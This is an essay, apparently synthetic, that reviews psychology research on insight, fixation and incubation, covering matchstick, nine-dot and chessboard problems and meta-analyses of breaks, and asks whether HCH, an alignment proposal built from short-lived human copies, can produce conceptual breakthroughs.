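# Insight, incubation and time-limited deliberators: does a conceptual breakthrough need one mind working for a long time?

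## Insight, incubation and the time-limited thinkers of HCH

Insight, in the psychology of problem solving, means solving a problem by coming to see it differently, often suddenly and with an "aha" feeling. Incubation is a period in which a person sets an unsolved problem aside before returning to it. Psychologists have studied both for about a century, mostly with small puzzles. Their findings are relevant to HCH, a proposal from research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want. HCH consists of many copies of one person who each think only briefly and consult one another. If new ideas need one mind working for a long time, HCH may be unable to produce them.

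### A stone in the sky

In *REM sleep favors the restructuring of problem-related semantic associations*, Bieth, Decat and colleagues (2026) gave 111 people (average age about 22) this riddle: Zoe throws a stone that lands in the sky. How can that happen, and in what setting?

A solver will probably begin by assuming that "sky" means the ordinary sky. The stone then has to go up and stay up, so the solver might try a very strong throw, a mountain top, an aeroplane or outer space. None of these works, because a stone that goes up into the sky doesn't *land* there. The answer is that Zoe is playing hopscotch. Players throw a stone into one part of a diagram on the ground and then hop along it, and in France the last part is traditionally a half-circle labelled "sky".

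Four terms describe what happens here. The solver's representation is their understanding of the problem's elements, its goal and the moves that seem allowed. At first, the solver assumes that the sky is overhead and considers only ways of getting a stone up to it. The solver reaches an impasse when there are no promising moves left to try. Fixation is the repeated return of a wrong idea that blocks better ones, as when each new attempt again assumes that the sky is overhead. Restructuring is a change in the representation that makes new moves available. Once the solver realizes that "sky" can mean a drawing on the floor, they start thinking about chalk and playgrounds, and the rest takes almost no work. Theories differ on what triggers restructuring.

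In a first attempt under a time limit, 25 of the 111 participants found the answer. Only 13 of those 25 reported an insight, so a correct answer and an "aha" don't always come together, even on a puzzle of this kind. (Bieth and colleagues wanted the riddle for a study of naps, and gave the others a second try after a break.)

The riddle is hard in this way by design. *Changes in semantic memory structure support successful problem-solving and analogical transfer* explains that it had to be a verbal problem with one solution, difficult enough to reveal a change in the solver, and with a usual reading that the solver has to overcome. That makes it convenient for the laboratory but also rather unusual. The solution depends on one word, and anyone who played hopscotch in a French schoolyard already has the concept needed to solve it. A breakthrough in physics or ethics may require a concept that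 nobody has yet.

### Wallas's four stages

For problems that take longer to solve than a riddle, researchers still use the vocabulary of the English social psychologist Graham Wallas, who distinguished four stages in *The Art of Thought* (1926). In preparation, the thinker investigates the problem "in all directions". In incubation, he is not consciously thinking about it. Illumination is the appearance of the "happy idea", together with the mental events just before and around it. In verification, he tests the idea and gives it an exact form.

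The scheme rests on thin evidence. According to Stokes (2007), Wallas built it largely on what the physicist Hermann von Helmholtz reported about his own thinking. A scientist's memories of his successes leave out the breaks after which no idea came, so they can't show that the breaks helped. Yet *Remembering the Stages, Forgetting the Person* (2026) reports that the stages still circulate as a foundational model of creativity a hundred years later.

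The Marginalian's *The Art of Thought* (2013) reprints long passages from Wallas's original, in which the four stages constantly overlap. A person may incubate one part of a problem while verifying another. Wallas thought incubation could happen during rest or during work on something else, and he often preferred the latter because it saves time. He even advised starting several problems in succession and deliberately leaving them unfinished. He wrote that the flash of insight ends a train of association that may have lasted for some time, after a run of failed trains taking anywhere from a few seconds to several hours. He also followed the mathematician Henri Poincaré in holding that unconscious work supplies only points of departure, and that the long calculations have to be done consciously afterwards.

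Described this way, preparation and verification look like work that several people could share. Incubation is harder to share because, in Wallas's account, the same person sets the problem aside and later returns to it.

### HCH

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, defined HCH in January 2016. He described a person, Hugh, with a machine that answers any question by perfectly imitating what Hugh would answer if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. The name is a recursive acronym for "Humans consulting HCH".

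*Epistemology of HCH* quotes Christiano as calling HCH "our best way to precisely specify" a human's "enlightened judgment", though he added that it had plenty of problems and that he knew of nothing better. HCH was meant to serve as a target for AI systems, since a system that answers questions the way a person's HCH would might count as aligned with that person. *Epistemology of HCH* compares it with coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what someone would want if they had all the facts, the time to consider every option and a good understanding of their own biases. HCH includes a procedure for reaching its ideal, which coherent extrapolated volition leaves open.

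The procedure needs some way to stop. If each Hugh passes his question on unchanged, the chain of copies never ends and no one does any work. A workable policy is for Hugh to answer whatever he can himself, and otherwise to split the question into smaller ones, put each to the machine and combine the replies. For example, Hugh might see that a mathematical conjecture would follow from three lemmas and ask for a proof of each. The copy given the first lemma may then split it into three more.

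A version of HCH has two parameters, the person, H, and the length of the episode, t, which is how long one copy can think before it must answer. In the ideal version, time stops for a copy while it waits for replies, so waiting doesn't count towards t. Proposed values of t vary widely. In an earlier text on "considered judgment", Christiano had the person "spend a few days" on the question. Ought, a research organisation that has run experiments on this way of working, set the limit at fifteen minutes in the scheme described below.

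A reader of Christiano's definition once asked what HCH could do if each copy had one day and could ask the next level ten questions, with ten levels in total. The reply was that this might be roughly enough to get from no calculus to general relativity, at least if copies could also pass along references to data, though most people were less optimistic. The reader objected that one day isn't enough to become fluent in calculus. Both had a point, since such a tree contains 1 + 10 + 100 + … + 10⁹ episodes, about 1.1 billion person-days or three million years of work, but nobody in it has thought about anything for more than a day.

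### Chains and trees

Thinkers with little time can combine their efforts in more than one way. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* writes H for a worker who has fifteen minutes, and f(x, n) for a method of solving task x with at most n calls to such a worker. The simplest way to use more than one call is a chain. With three calls it looks like this:

f(x, 3) = H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init")))

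The innermost worker goes first and gets the task, the number of calls remaining (2), and a placeholder where earlier work would go. The next worker gets the same task, the number 1, and whatever the first one wrote. The last worker sees a 0, which means that nobody follows, and has to produce the answer.

Each worker can leave notes for a successor, provided that the worker has time to write them and the successor has time to read them. If notes take five of each worker's fifteen minutes, three workers have thirty minutes of new thinking between them instead of forty-five. If the problem's history takes fifteen minutes to read, progress stops because the next worker has no time left for new thinking.

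In a tree, workers ask other workers sub-questions, and those workers may do the same. Ought's example is the product 351 × 5019. A worker can ask one copy for 300 × 5019 and another for 51 × 5019, receive 1,505,700 and 255,969, and add them to get 1,761,669. Neither copy needs to know what its answer is for. HCH is the limiting case of such a tree, with no bound on the number of calls.

The hopscotch riddle shows how a tree of workers differs from a chain. In a tree, the worker at the top chooses the sub-questions, so they reflect that worker's representation of the problem. "How high can a person throw a stone?" and "What could hold a stone up?" are sensible, self-contained questions, but no number of good answers to them will change the assumption that the sky is the one overhead. "What else do people call a sky?" would lead straight to the solution, but somebody has to think of asking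 it. In a chain, each successor gets the original task again, and so has a new chance to read it differently, but also gets the predecessor's notes, which may pass on the fixation.

Factored cognition means solving a task by splitting it into self-contained parts that people can each do in a short time. The factored cognition hypothesis is that this can work for hard tasks generally. Ought's examples range from explaining why someone in a book acted as they did to writing a paper that substantially advances the state of the art in language processing. Ought points out that workers who can pass references to data they have not read could together carry out any computation, since each could perform a single step of a universal Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. This only shows that people working in short episodes can execute any procedure that somebody has already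 written down, and an open problem does not yet have such a procedure.

Pausing a worker while sub-questions are being answered is also harder with real people. Ought considers stopping the worker's timer, but objects that the worker would keep thinking, which breaks the time limit. It prefers to have a different worker take over when the replies arrive. Any thoughts the first worker hasn't written down are then lost, which Ought judges probably acceptable if workers can add notes. A large part of the question here is whether that loss is acceptable when the worker has a half-formed idea.

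### Long thinking or bureaucracy

In 2021 several alignment researchers, including Ajeya Cotra, argued in the comments on one of her essays about what these short episodes add up to. Rohin Shah used the example of a business owner who needs a contract but knows no law. An owner who could study the relevant law for a year might do as well as an expert, and the hope for HCH was that a huge team of copies of the owner, say 2¹⁰⁰, could do as well without that year of study. John Wentworth asked where people got the idea that HCH yields the benefits of a human thinking for a long time, since he saw no reason to expect that it would.

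Cotra answered with the example of choosing a house. With enough time, she would visit every neighbourhood in every city and judge each one on safety, walkability, price and so on. With an army of clones, she could send one to examine each feature of each neighbourhood, have others form an overall view of each place, and choose between the places through a knockout tournament. Wentworth replied that the idea therefore assumes that problems factor, and Cotra agreed. Christiano confirmed that he hoped the whole system would be comparable to one person thinking for a long time. He said that nobody knew whether it would work, and that "a human thinking 10,000 years" has no clear meaning, which HCH was partly an attempt to provide.

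Shah then weakened the claim, writing that the comparison needn't be literally true. He said the safety argument requires that a large team of non-experts could be as capable as an expert. Wentworth found that more sensible, but thought the talk of long thinking was misleading because it suggests a structural similarity that doesn't exist. He described HCH as "more like an infinite bureaucracy", with underlings who think for a short time and have underlings of their own. Cotra said that she had known this all along and had meant only that HCH might replicate the *benefits* of long thinking.

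By the end, nobody disputed the structure, and the disagreement was about whether hard problems can be split into smaller ones. The house-buying example doesn't help much with that question, because it is about the most favourable case for splitting that one could pick. The buyer knows from the start what the options are and which features count, so she never has to change how she represents the problem.

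The question is pressing for philosophy because HCH is supposed to specify enlightened judgment. One intuition listed in *Epistemology of HCH* is that such judgment should draw on many perspectives on a problem instead of only the most obvious one. If a good answer to "what would make the future go well?" depends on a moral concept that no one has yet formed, an HCH that can't form it will return a careful answer in the old terms, and readers may not be able to tell from the answer that anything is missing. A participant in another discussion defended HCH against the comparison with bureaucracies, arguing that the copies share their values and so have less to fight over than the staff of a real office. The same person conceded that very long moral reflection is among the tasks least suited to HCH, unless each copy has much more than a day, because the people reflecting would have to change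 a good deal along the way.

### Four claims

"A breakthrough needs one mind working for a long time" can mean at least four things, and they make different trouble for HCH.

The claim that a breakthrough needs one mind working for a long time can mean that the time must be uninterrupted, because the thinker has to hold so much in mind at once that any break before the end loses it. If so, HCH fails on every problem that needs more uninterrupted time than t, the length of an episode. Longer episodes would fix this, and one can try to measure how much longer they need to be.

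A nearly opposite claim is that the thinker needs pauses in which the same mind leaves the problem and then comes back to it. No copy in the ideal HCH gets a pause, because no time passes for it while it waits. How much that matters depends on what a pause does. If a pause mainly lets a wrong idea fade, a fresh copy who never had the idea is at least as well off. But if the mind keeps working on the problem unconsciously, a fresh copy has missed that work.

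Or the time may matter because knowledge takes time to accumulate. Choosing an H who already has the knowledge solves part of this problem, since all of a physicist's copies start out knowing physics. But some knowledge comes only from years of work on the problem that HCH is supposed to solve.

The last possibility is that the thinker comes to understand something that notes can't convey to anyone else, even a copy of the same person. This would be the most damaging of the four for HCH, because extra copies don't help if what one copy understands is lost when its episode ends. It is also easy to assert but hard to test, since a failed handover may only mean that someone wrote poor notes.

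## How a problem's representation changes

The simplest way for HCH to find a new way of seeing a problem is for one copy to find it within its episode. Whether the copy has time depends on how such a change happens. The Gestalt psychologists, whose school began in Germany in the 1910s, thought that solving a problem meant reorganizing one's view of the whole situation. Their experiments on what prevents this are still the usual starting point.

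### Boxes, strings and jars

Karl Duncker asked people to fix candles to a door at eye level. They had matches, tacks and small cardboard boxes, and the solution was to tack the boxes to the door as shelves. People who got the boxes full of candles, matches and tacks did much worse than those who got them empty, apparently because they saw the boxes only as containers. Duncker called this functional fixedness. When Robert Adamson repeated the experiment in 1952 with a twenty-minute limit, 86% of the students with empty boxes solved the problem, compared with 41% of those with full ones.

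Norman Maier (1931) hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie the ends together. One solution was to tie a pair of pliers to a cord and set it swinging. About 39% of his 61 participants thought of this without help. Maier then brushed against one of the cords, as if by accident, so that it swayed. With this or a further hint, another 38% found the solution, often within a minute of the cord moving. Few of them mentioned the swaying cord when he asked how they had got the idea.

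Abraham Luchins (1942) had people measure water with three jars. With jars of 21, 127 and 3 units, they could get 100 units by filling the largest jar, then pouring from it to fill the 21-unit jar once and the 3-unit jar twice. After several problems that needed this method, he gave them jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and asked for 20. The method still works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3), but 23 − 3 is much quicker. Most people who had practised the method used it anyway, while people without the practice hardly ever did.

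Remembering a few misleading words can make a problem harder to solve. Gauselmann and Tempel (2024), in *Preventing fixation*, used remote associates problems, in which the solver is given three words and must find a fourth that goes with each of them. In one problem, the words were German for "hut", "food" and "tax", and the solution was "dog", since German has compound words for a kennel, dog food and dog tax. Participants had first studied lists that included "mountain", "bowl" and "money", each of which goes with only one of the three. A group told to remember these misleading words solved 27.3% of the affected problems and 43.5% of the others. A group told to forget them solved about 37% of both.

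In HCH, it matters where a fixation comes from. Luchins's participants developed theirs during the last few minutes of work, so a fresh copy could pick it up only from notes. Someone who reads notes to continue the work is trying to remember them, which was the harmful condition in Gauselmann and Tempel's experiment. Duncker's participants became fixated because of how he laid out the materials and because they had spent a lifetime keeping things in boxes. A fresh copy has the same lifetime of experience, so if it gets the same description of the problem, it will probably get stuck in the same place.

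The wording of a problem can make it much easier or harder to solve. *The Eyes as a Mirror of the Unconscious* (Macchi, Turco and colleagues, 2026) uses a puzzle about three boxes. One holds two white balls, one holds two black balls, and one holds a ball of each colour, but someone has switched the labels so that every box is labelled wrongly. The task is to find the smallest number of balls one has to take out to know what is in every box. The answer is one, taken from the box labelled as mixed. That box can't be mixed, so both its balls are the same colour, and the contents of the other two boxes follow. In an earlier study by Mosconi, 15% of people solved this. When he reworded the puzzle to introduce the labels at the start, 60% did. The writer of a sub-question in HCH also has to choose its wording, usually before anyone knows which detail will matter.

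### Moving one matchstick

The Gestalt psychologists said little about how a reorganization happens. Stellan Ohlsson developed a step-by-step account, representational change theory, in the 1980s and 1990s. In his account, reading a problem brings to mind whatever past experience seems relevant, and this determines which moves the solver considers. If none of those moves works, the solver reaches an impasse. Continued failure then changes the representation without the solver deciding to change it. Other knowledge already in memory becomes active and suggests new moves. If one of these quickly leads to the answer, the solution feels sudden to the solver.

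Ohlsson described several ways in which a representation can change. Re-encoding means reinterpreting an element of the problem, such as reading "sky" as part of a hopscotch diagram. Constraint relaxation means dropping an assumption about what counts as a solution. Someone locked out of a house normally assumes that the door must not be damaged, and will look for an axe only after dropping that assumption. Chunk decomposition means breaking a familiar pattern into parts. This is easy for the numeral VII, because V and I have meanings of their own, but hard for X, because its two slanted sticks don't.

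Knoblich, Ohlsson and colleagues (1999), in *Constraint Relaxation and Chunk Decomposition in Insight Problem Solving*, tested the last two mechanisms with matchstick arithmetic. The solver sees a false equation in Roman numerals made of matchsticks and has to make it true by moving one stick. One move is always enough, so a problem is hard only if the right move is hard to think of.

The matchstick equation III = III + III looks like a wrong sum, so the solver will probably try to change the numbers, but moving a stick from one numeral to another doesn't help. Taking the vertical stick from the plus sign leaves a minus, but adding that stick to any of the numerals still leaves a false equation. The solution is to turn the stick on its side and put it back, so that the plus becomes an equals sign: III = III = III. To think of this, the solver has to stop assuming both that the operations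 in an equation are fixed and that an equation has to state the result of a calculation.

Knoblich and colleagues predicted that the more of the equation an assumption governed, the harder it would be to drop. People should find it easiest to accept that a numeral can change, harder to accept that a plus sign can, and hardest to accept that the whole equation can take an unfamiliar form. They also predicted that problems that require taking an X apart would be harder than those that only require taking a stick from a numeral like VII. They gave twenty students in Hamburg a set of problems, with up to five minutes for each, and then a second set with different equations of the same kinds.

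| Example | Solution | What the solver has to accept | Median time, first set | Median time, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VI = VII + I | VII = VI + I | Numerals can change | 40 s | 33 s |
| XI = III + III | VI = III + III | An X can come apart | 140 s | 42 s |
| I = II + II | I = III − II | A plus can become a minus | 155 s | 38 s |
| III = III + III | III = III = III | An equation can have two equals signs | 300 s (the limit) | 10 s |

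The median of 300 seconds means at least half of the students hadn't solved III = III + III when time ran out. The order was similar among 78 students in Chicago. They solved 96% of the problems in which only numerals change and 90% of those in which a plus becomes a minus, but fewer than half solved the problem with two equals signs or the one with the X.

Students did much better on the second set and were about equally likely to solve each of the four kinds of problem. However, the experimenters had told them the solution to every problem they failed, so some of the improvement came from instruction. This means that such a representation is very easy to pass on. Being shown one solution helped a student more than five minutes of thinking had. Even a hint from the form of earlier equations was enough. In a further experiment, 61% of students solved problems like III = III + III without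 preparation, in a median time of 175 seconds. When students had first worked on equations that already contained two equals signs, 94% solved them, in a median time of 11 seconds. If one copy in HCH finds such a representation and recognizes that it works, the others can adopt it with very little work.

Knoblich and colleagues also used their results to argue against the idea that solvers are in a rut, where each repetition of a wrong thought makes the next more likely. On that view, a solver needs a pause or some change in the surroundings to get out. These students had no pause and looked at an unchanging screen, but many of them still solved the hard problems. So restructuring doesn't always require a pause, though one might still have helped the students who failed. The experiments recorded only answers and times, so we can't tell which of the successful students had really been stuck.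 *Resolving Impasses in Problem Solving* describes an attempt to observe the process more closely by recording eye movements on similar problems. The data fitted the predictions the researchers had derived from constraint relaxation and chunk decomposition.

### Noticing that an approach can't work

If failure changes a representation, it matters when the solver notices that they are failing. James MacGregor, Thomas Ormerod and Edward Chronicle built their 2001 progress-monitoring theory around this idea. Their main example was the nine-dot problem, in which the solver has to connect three rows of three dots with four straight lines without lifting the pen. The lines in the solution extend beyond the square formed by the dots, and very few people find it.

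According to the theory, people choose each line to take in as many new dots as possible, and compare their progress with the number of dots per line they still need. Covering nine dots with four lines requires an average of 2.25 new dots per line. Suppose that a solver draws along the top row (three dots), down the right side (two more) and back along the bottom (two more). After each of these lines, the solver needs exactly two dots per remaining line, so the approach seems to be working. But the fourth line can reach only one of the two dots that are left. The solver discovers only at the last step that the approach fails, and then perhaps tries a slightly different route inside the square. People who can plan several lines ahead should discover the failure earlier, and so start looking for another kind of line sooner.

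Representational change theory would attribute the difficulty to an assumption that the lines have to stay inside the square. That assumption can't be the only difficulty, because Robert Weisberg and Joseph Alba found in 1981 that most people still failed after being told they could draw outside it. Ohlsson himself, with Trina Kershaw, argued in 2004 that the problem has several sources of difficulty. The two theories are easier to combine than the debate between them suggests, since representational change theory is mostly about what people have to change, and the other is mostly about when they begin to look for something new.

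Progress monitoring is awkward for a tree of workers. If four copies are each asked "Which line would cover the most remaining dots?", all of them can answer correctly and none will notice anything wrong. Somebody has to keep count for the whole puzzle and treat a shortfall of one dot as a reason to doubt the approach, instead of asking for a better fourth line.

Craig Kaplan and Herbert Simon (1990) studied a problem where the evidence against an approach builds up over many attempts. Two opposite corners are removed from a chessboard, and people must decide whether 31 dominoes can cover the remaining 62 squares if each domino covers two neighbouring squares. Most people start by trying to place dominoes, but the number of arrangements is enormous, and none of them works. Each domino covers one square of each colour, but opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares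 of one colour and 30 of the other.

Kaplan and Simon argued that people search for a better representation much as they search for a move, and that a good method is to notice what stays constant. Every time someone places thirty dominoes and gets stuck, the two squares left over have the same colour. People did better when the board drew attention to this. Those who saw the words "bread" and "butter" on alternate squares were especially quick, presumably because the words suggest pairs. One graduate student kept the wrong representation and failed to solve the problem, despite working on it for 18 hours and filling 61 pages with notes.

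Several copies could notice this kind of pattern together, but only if they report more than whether they succeeded. If ten of them each try to cover the board and fail, the copy that asked them needs to know which squares were left over to see the pattern.

### Sudden or gradual

Kaplan and Simon treat insight as a form of ordinary search. This fits what is often called the "business-as-usual" view, that people solve insight problems through the same deliberate, gradual work as other problems. On the special-process view, insight involves a different process, largely outside the solver's awareness and control. If the business-as-usual view is right, it is more plausible that many people could share the work, because one person can write down deliberate steps and give them to another.

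Janet Metcalfe and David Wiebe (1987) produced the best-known evidence that insight involves a special process. They asked people to rate every fifteen seconds how close they felt to a solution. On algebra problems the ratings rose gradually. On insight problems they stayed fairly flat until shortly before the answer. This shows that people couldn't tell they were about to solve an insight problem. It is weaker evidence that they weren't making gradual progress, since they may have been making progress they couldn't feel.

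Studies disagree about whether working memory, the ability to hold and use information over a short time, helps with insight. If insight is ordinary search, people with more working memory should be better at it, and Adam Chuderski and Jan Jastrzębski (2018) found a strong relation. But Marci DeCaro and colleagues (2016) found that higher capacity could be a disadvantage on matchstick problems that required dropping an assumption. An earlier study by Ivan Ash and Jennifer Wiley (2006) may explain part of the conflict. Working memory predicted success on problems with many plausible first moves, but not on versions with few, where people quickly run out of moves and the remaining work is mostly restructuring. If that is right, working memory matters mainly for the search before the impasse, which is also the easiest part to divide.

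More recent studies have tried to measure restructuring directly. In *Changes in semantic memory structure support successful problem-solving and analogical transfer*, researchers asked people to rate how closely related 190 pairs of words were, before and after they worked on a riddle like the one about hopscotch. They turned each person's ratings into a network, with words as points and ratings as link strengths. Among people who solved the riddle, words relevant to the solution became more closely linked, and so did words that are normally far apart in meaning. A second study with 151 people replicated the result for distant words but mostly not the one for relevant words. After a third study, in which some people were told the answer, the researchers concluded that the changes in relevant words might just come from knowing the solution, whereas the changes in distant words had helped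 people find it.

That conclusion is uncertain because the second set of ratings always came after the attempt, so solving the riddle may have caused the change. The effect is also small. In the second study, the models based on distant words classified people as solvers or non-solvers with a balanced accuracy of 52% to 57%, where guessing would give 50%.

Macchi and colleagues looked for signs of unconscious restructuring by measuring people's pupils, which widen with mental effort. Forty people spent four minutes on the puzzle about the three boxes, and none solved it. They then did simple sums for eight minutes and returned to the puzzle, and 11 solved it. During the sums, the pupils of those who would later fail gradually shrank, as did those of a control group who had not seen the puzzle. The 11 future solvers' pupils stayed about the same size. Macchi and colleagues take this as a sign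 of "unconscious analytic thought", a demanding and goal-directed process that continues while the conscious mind is busy.

A fresh copy in HCH would miss such work, if it exists. But there were only 11 solvers, the difference between the groups only just reached significance (p = 0.048), and the estimate for the solvers is so imprecise that their decline could have been almost as steep as that of the others. The solvers may also have been thinking about the boxes consciously. Macchi and colleagues reply that the solvers would then have done worse on the sums. The solvers did complete the fewest sums (211 on average, against 219 for the non-solvers and 229 for the control group), although differences of that size could easily be chance.

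### Mathematicians at the blackboard

Tabatabaeian, O'bi and colleagues (2025), in *An information-theoretic foreshadowing of mathematicians' sudden insights*, studied experts working on harder problems. They filmed six mathematicians with PhD-level training, each working alone at a blackboard in their own department. Each tried to prove two conjectures from the Putnam competition, a contest for American and Canadian undergraduates where the median score is usually zero or one out of 120. One researcher recorded every shift of attention from one piece of writing or drawing on the board to another. A second identified 24 moments when a mathematician expressed an insight aloud, for example with "aha" or "oh, I see".

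To test whether the mathematicians behaved differently before these moments, the researchers calculated the surprisal of each shift of attention, −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability of that shift given what the mathematician had done in the previous sixty seconds. A shift with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1, and one with a probability of one eighth has a surprisal of 3. One mathematician kept shifting her attention from a line that represented an interval to a nearby list of numbers. About thirty seconds before an insight, she shifted from the line to a triangle on the other side of the board, which had a probability of only 0.11.

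Average surprisal was 1.23 just before an insight and 1.07 when no insight was near. It began to rise more than two minutes before the mathematician said anything. The probability of a typical shift fell from about 48% to about 43%, a real but modest difference that would probably not let an observer predict a particular insight. The coders marked what the mathematicians felt to be insights, and some of those ideas may have been wrong.

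The researchers used a simple model to explain how a gradual change could produce a sudden insight. Let *U* be the mathematician's understanding, from 0 for a complete misconception to 1 for a perfect grasp of the problem. Apart from random noise, it changes at the rate

d*U*/d*t* = γ(1 − *U*)² / (0.1² + (1 − *U*)²) − *U*(1 − *U*)

The first term pushes understanding up, with a strength set by γ, and the second pulls it back towards the original idea. The pull is strongest at *U* = 0.5, where it equals 0.25 and the push is about 0.96γ. While γ is below roughly 0.26, the push can't overcome the pull, and understanding stays low. If γ slowly rises past that value, the low state disappears and *U* climbs quickly towards 1. Shortly before this happens, *U* fluctuates more, and in the model those fluctuations make behaviour less predictable.

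Tabatabaeian and colleagues' model shows that a sudden insight is compatible with steady change underneath, though they don't claim that a mind works this way. The result makes the warmth ratings much weaker evidence for a special process, but it doesn't settle the dispute in favour of deliberate search. The mathematicians may have decided to try unusual connections, or frustration may have loosened their attachment to the first idea without their noticing. The researchers also raise the possibility that the board itself helps, because it puts old ideas next to each other, where the mathematicians can connect them at a glance.

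The mathematicians in the study wrote constantly and sometimes spoke, and they still had an insight about every ten minutes. This is mildly reassuring for copies that have to write notes as they go, because Macchi and colleagues hold that people solve fewer insight problems when they have to talk through their reasoning at the same time.

### How many minutes it took

Nearly all of the successful restructuring in these experiments would fit into a single episode, even one of fifteen minutes. The matchstick problems had a five-minute limit. In the first study of semantic networks, people had ten minutes for a riddle, and correct answers to riddles of a new kind took three and a half minutes on average. The mathematicians spent about twenty minutes on each conjecture. An episode of a day or more would be long enough for all of these tasks, including the graduate student's 18 hours at the chessboard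 if he didn't sleep.

These times partly reflect how the experiments are designed, though. Researchers choose puzzles that a reasonable number of people can solve in one session, and they count anyone who would have needed an hour as a failure. In the same study of riddles, only about 16% of first attempts succeeded within the ten minutes. The average of three and a half minutes covers only those successes, so it doesn't show how long the other attempts would have taken or whether more time would have helped.

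The blackboard study comes closest to the situation of a copy in HCH, who is a trained person alone with a hard question. A fifteen-minute limit would have ended the average session about five minutes early. If a mathematician were stopped two minutes before an insight, they might already have been making the unusual connections that tend to come first, without knowing that these were worth writing down.

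## Whether setting a problem aside helps

A mathematician who is stuck on a problem can set it aside and return to it the next day, but a copy in HCH can't do this once its episode is over. How much this limits HCH depends on whether breaks help, and why.

### Work, break, return

In the standard experiment, everyone works on a problem for a fixed time. One group then stops, does something else and returns to the problem. A control group works for the same total time without stopping. If the first group solves more, the difference is an incubation effect.

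Without a control group that keeps working, it's hard to separate the effect of a break from the effect of a second try. When Bieth and colleagues gave the hopscotch riddle again to the 84 people who had missed it, ten solved it, and whether people had spent the break awake or asleep made no significant difference. But all 84 had a break, so those ten might also have solved it by carrying on. The same doubt applies to the 11 people who solved Macchi and colleagues' puzzle about the three boxes after eight minutes of sums.

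Researchers usually fill the break with another task, because people who are simply resting may go on thinking about the problem.

### How big the effect is

In *Does incubation enhance problem solving?*, Sio and Ormerod (2009) combined the results of 117 studies. The average effect was a Cohen's d of about 0.32, meaning that people who took a break scored about 0.32 standard deviations higher on average than people who didn't. A typical person who took a break did better than about 63% of those who didn't.

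The effect was largest on divergent thinking tasks, where people have to give many answers instead of one (for example, listing as many unusual uses for a brick as they can). It averaged 0.65 on those tasks and was smaller on word and visual puzzles that depend on a single insight.

Breaks had a larger effect when people had worked on the problem for longer beforehand. But the effect is measured against people who kept working, and they may gain less from continuing the longer they have been stuck. This can make a break look better even if the earlier work didn't make it more useful, so the finding doesn't establish that thinkers should immerse themselves in a problem before setting it aside.

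Breaks helped less when people did demanding tasks during them. On word puzzles, an easy task helped more than rest, which surprised Sio and Ormerod. This counts against two simple explanations of incubation, that people recover from tiredness or that they secretly keep working on the problem. If either were right, rest should have helped most.

A newer meta-analysis, *Exploration of impact of incubation on creativity* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024), found a similar average effect of d = 0.393 (95% confidence interval 0.253 to 0.533), based on 195 effect sizes from 52 studies. This means that the typical person who took a break did better than about 65% of the control group, with a confidence interval of 60% to 70%.

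However, the two analyses differ on what people should do during the break, because Liu and colleagues found that its mental demands made no reliable difference. They found that cues mattered, but their description is hard to interpret because they call the mean effect with misleading cues "stronger and more negative", yet also take it to suggest that breaks encourage unconventional thinking.

The confidence interval allows for chance in the studies averaged, but not for experiments that researchers left unpublished because the break had no effect. It is uncertain how much their absence inflates the figures for incubation, but a neighbouring field gives some idea of what is possible. Sio and Lortie-Forgues (2024), in *The Impact of Creativity Training on Creative Performance*, combined 169 studies of programmes meant to make people more creative. The average effect was 0.53 before they adjusted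 for publication bias and between 0.29 and 0.32 afterwards. If the figure from Liu and colleagues shrank in the same proportion, it would be a little over 0.2.

An experiment would need almost 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small, but many groups in this field have a few dozen. A single experiment is therefore weak evidence, whether or not it finds an effect.

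Even so, failures to find a benefit from breaks have accumulated for divergent thinking, where the average effect had been highest. *Some Effects of Sex and Culture on Creativity, No Effect of Incubation* (Kazemian, Borhani and colleagues, 2024) reports one, and several more come from research on mind wandering. The 0.65 for divergent tasks now looks like the least secure number in the literature. Breaks probably help a little on average, but a stuck person can't rely on one.

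### Forgetting the wrong idea

Perhaps a break helps because wrong ideas fade from memory. Herbert Simon suggested a version of this in 1966, and Steven Smith and Steven Blankenship later tested it with misleading clues. If this explanation is right, breaks should help most on problems with a tempting wrong answer, and longer breaks should help more than short ones. Anything else that weakens the memory of the wrong idea should also help.

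Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan (2016), in *Interrupted*, examined whether very short looks at a problem could stop a wrong idea from taking hold. Forty-eight students at Carnegie Mellon University tried twenty remote associates problems, ten of them misleading. One misleading problem gave the words "stick", "point" and "maker". The answer is "match", but "pin" goes with the first two words and comes to mind easily.

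One group saw each problem once, for 30 seconds. The other saw each problem up to three times, for 10 seconds each time, with other problems in between. On the misleading problems, the interrupted group solved an average of 4.22 out of ten and the uninterrupted group solved 3.12 (p = .03, d = .69). On the ten neutral problems, the scores were 3.61 and 3.48, which is no real difference.

The gap on the misleading problems widened over the 30 seconds, as expected if "pin" was getting stronger for people who kept looking. A second experiment, with 172 students, gave nearly the same result for misleading problems, 4.29 against 3.35.

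After each correct answer in the first experiment, the students said whether they had reached it through insight or deliberate search. Short looks roughly doubled the number of deliberate solutions, from 1.56 to 3.30, but did not significantly change the number of insights. So the interruptions seem to have helped people search deliberately past "pin".

A break in the middle did not hurt performance on the neutral problems and improved it on the misleading ones. This is evidence against the claim that a thinker needs uninterrupted time, at least for problems a person can hold in mind all at once. The result supports HCH, although ten seconds is far shorter than any proposed episode.

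But the same student came back each time. A student who had already rejected "pin" might remember that it failed. A fresh copy would probably think of "pin" first, as its predecessor did, and spend part of its ten seconds finding out why it doesn't fit. The predecessor could leave a note saying "not pin", but that might backfire, as trying to remember misleading words did for Gauselmann and Tempel's participants. Nobody seems to have compared having the same person return to a problem with having different people take the second and third looks.

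A change of scene may also help someone drop a wrong idea. In *Old Problems in New Contexts*, Smith and Beda (2019) start from the stories of Archimedes in his bath and Newton in a garden. They suggest that people associate wrong ideas with the place where they had them, so staying at the same desk keeps bringing those ideas back.

The 146 students first memorized three misleading words for each problem, shown on top of a photograph of a place such as an airport or a restaurant. For the problem "luck", "belly" and "pie" (the answer is "pot"), the misleading words were "fortune", "fat" and "chart". After practising these words three times, the students had five seconds to solve each problem, shown on the same photograph as its misleading words. They solved 42% of the problems, while people in an earlier study had solved 60% of them without this preparation.

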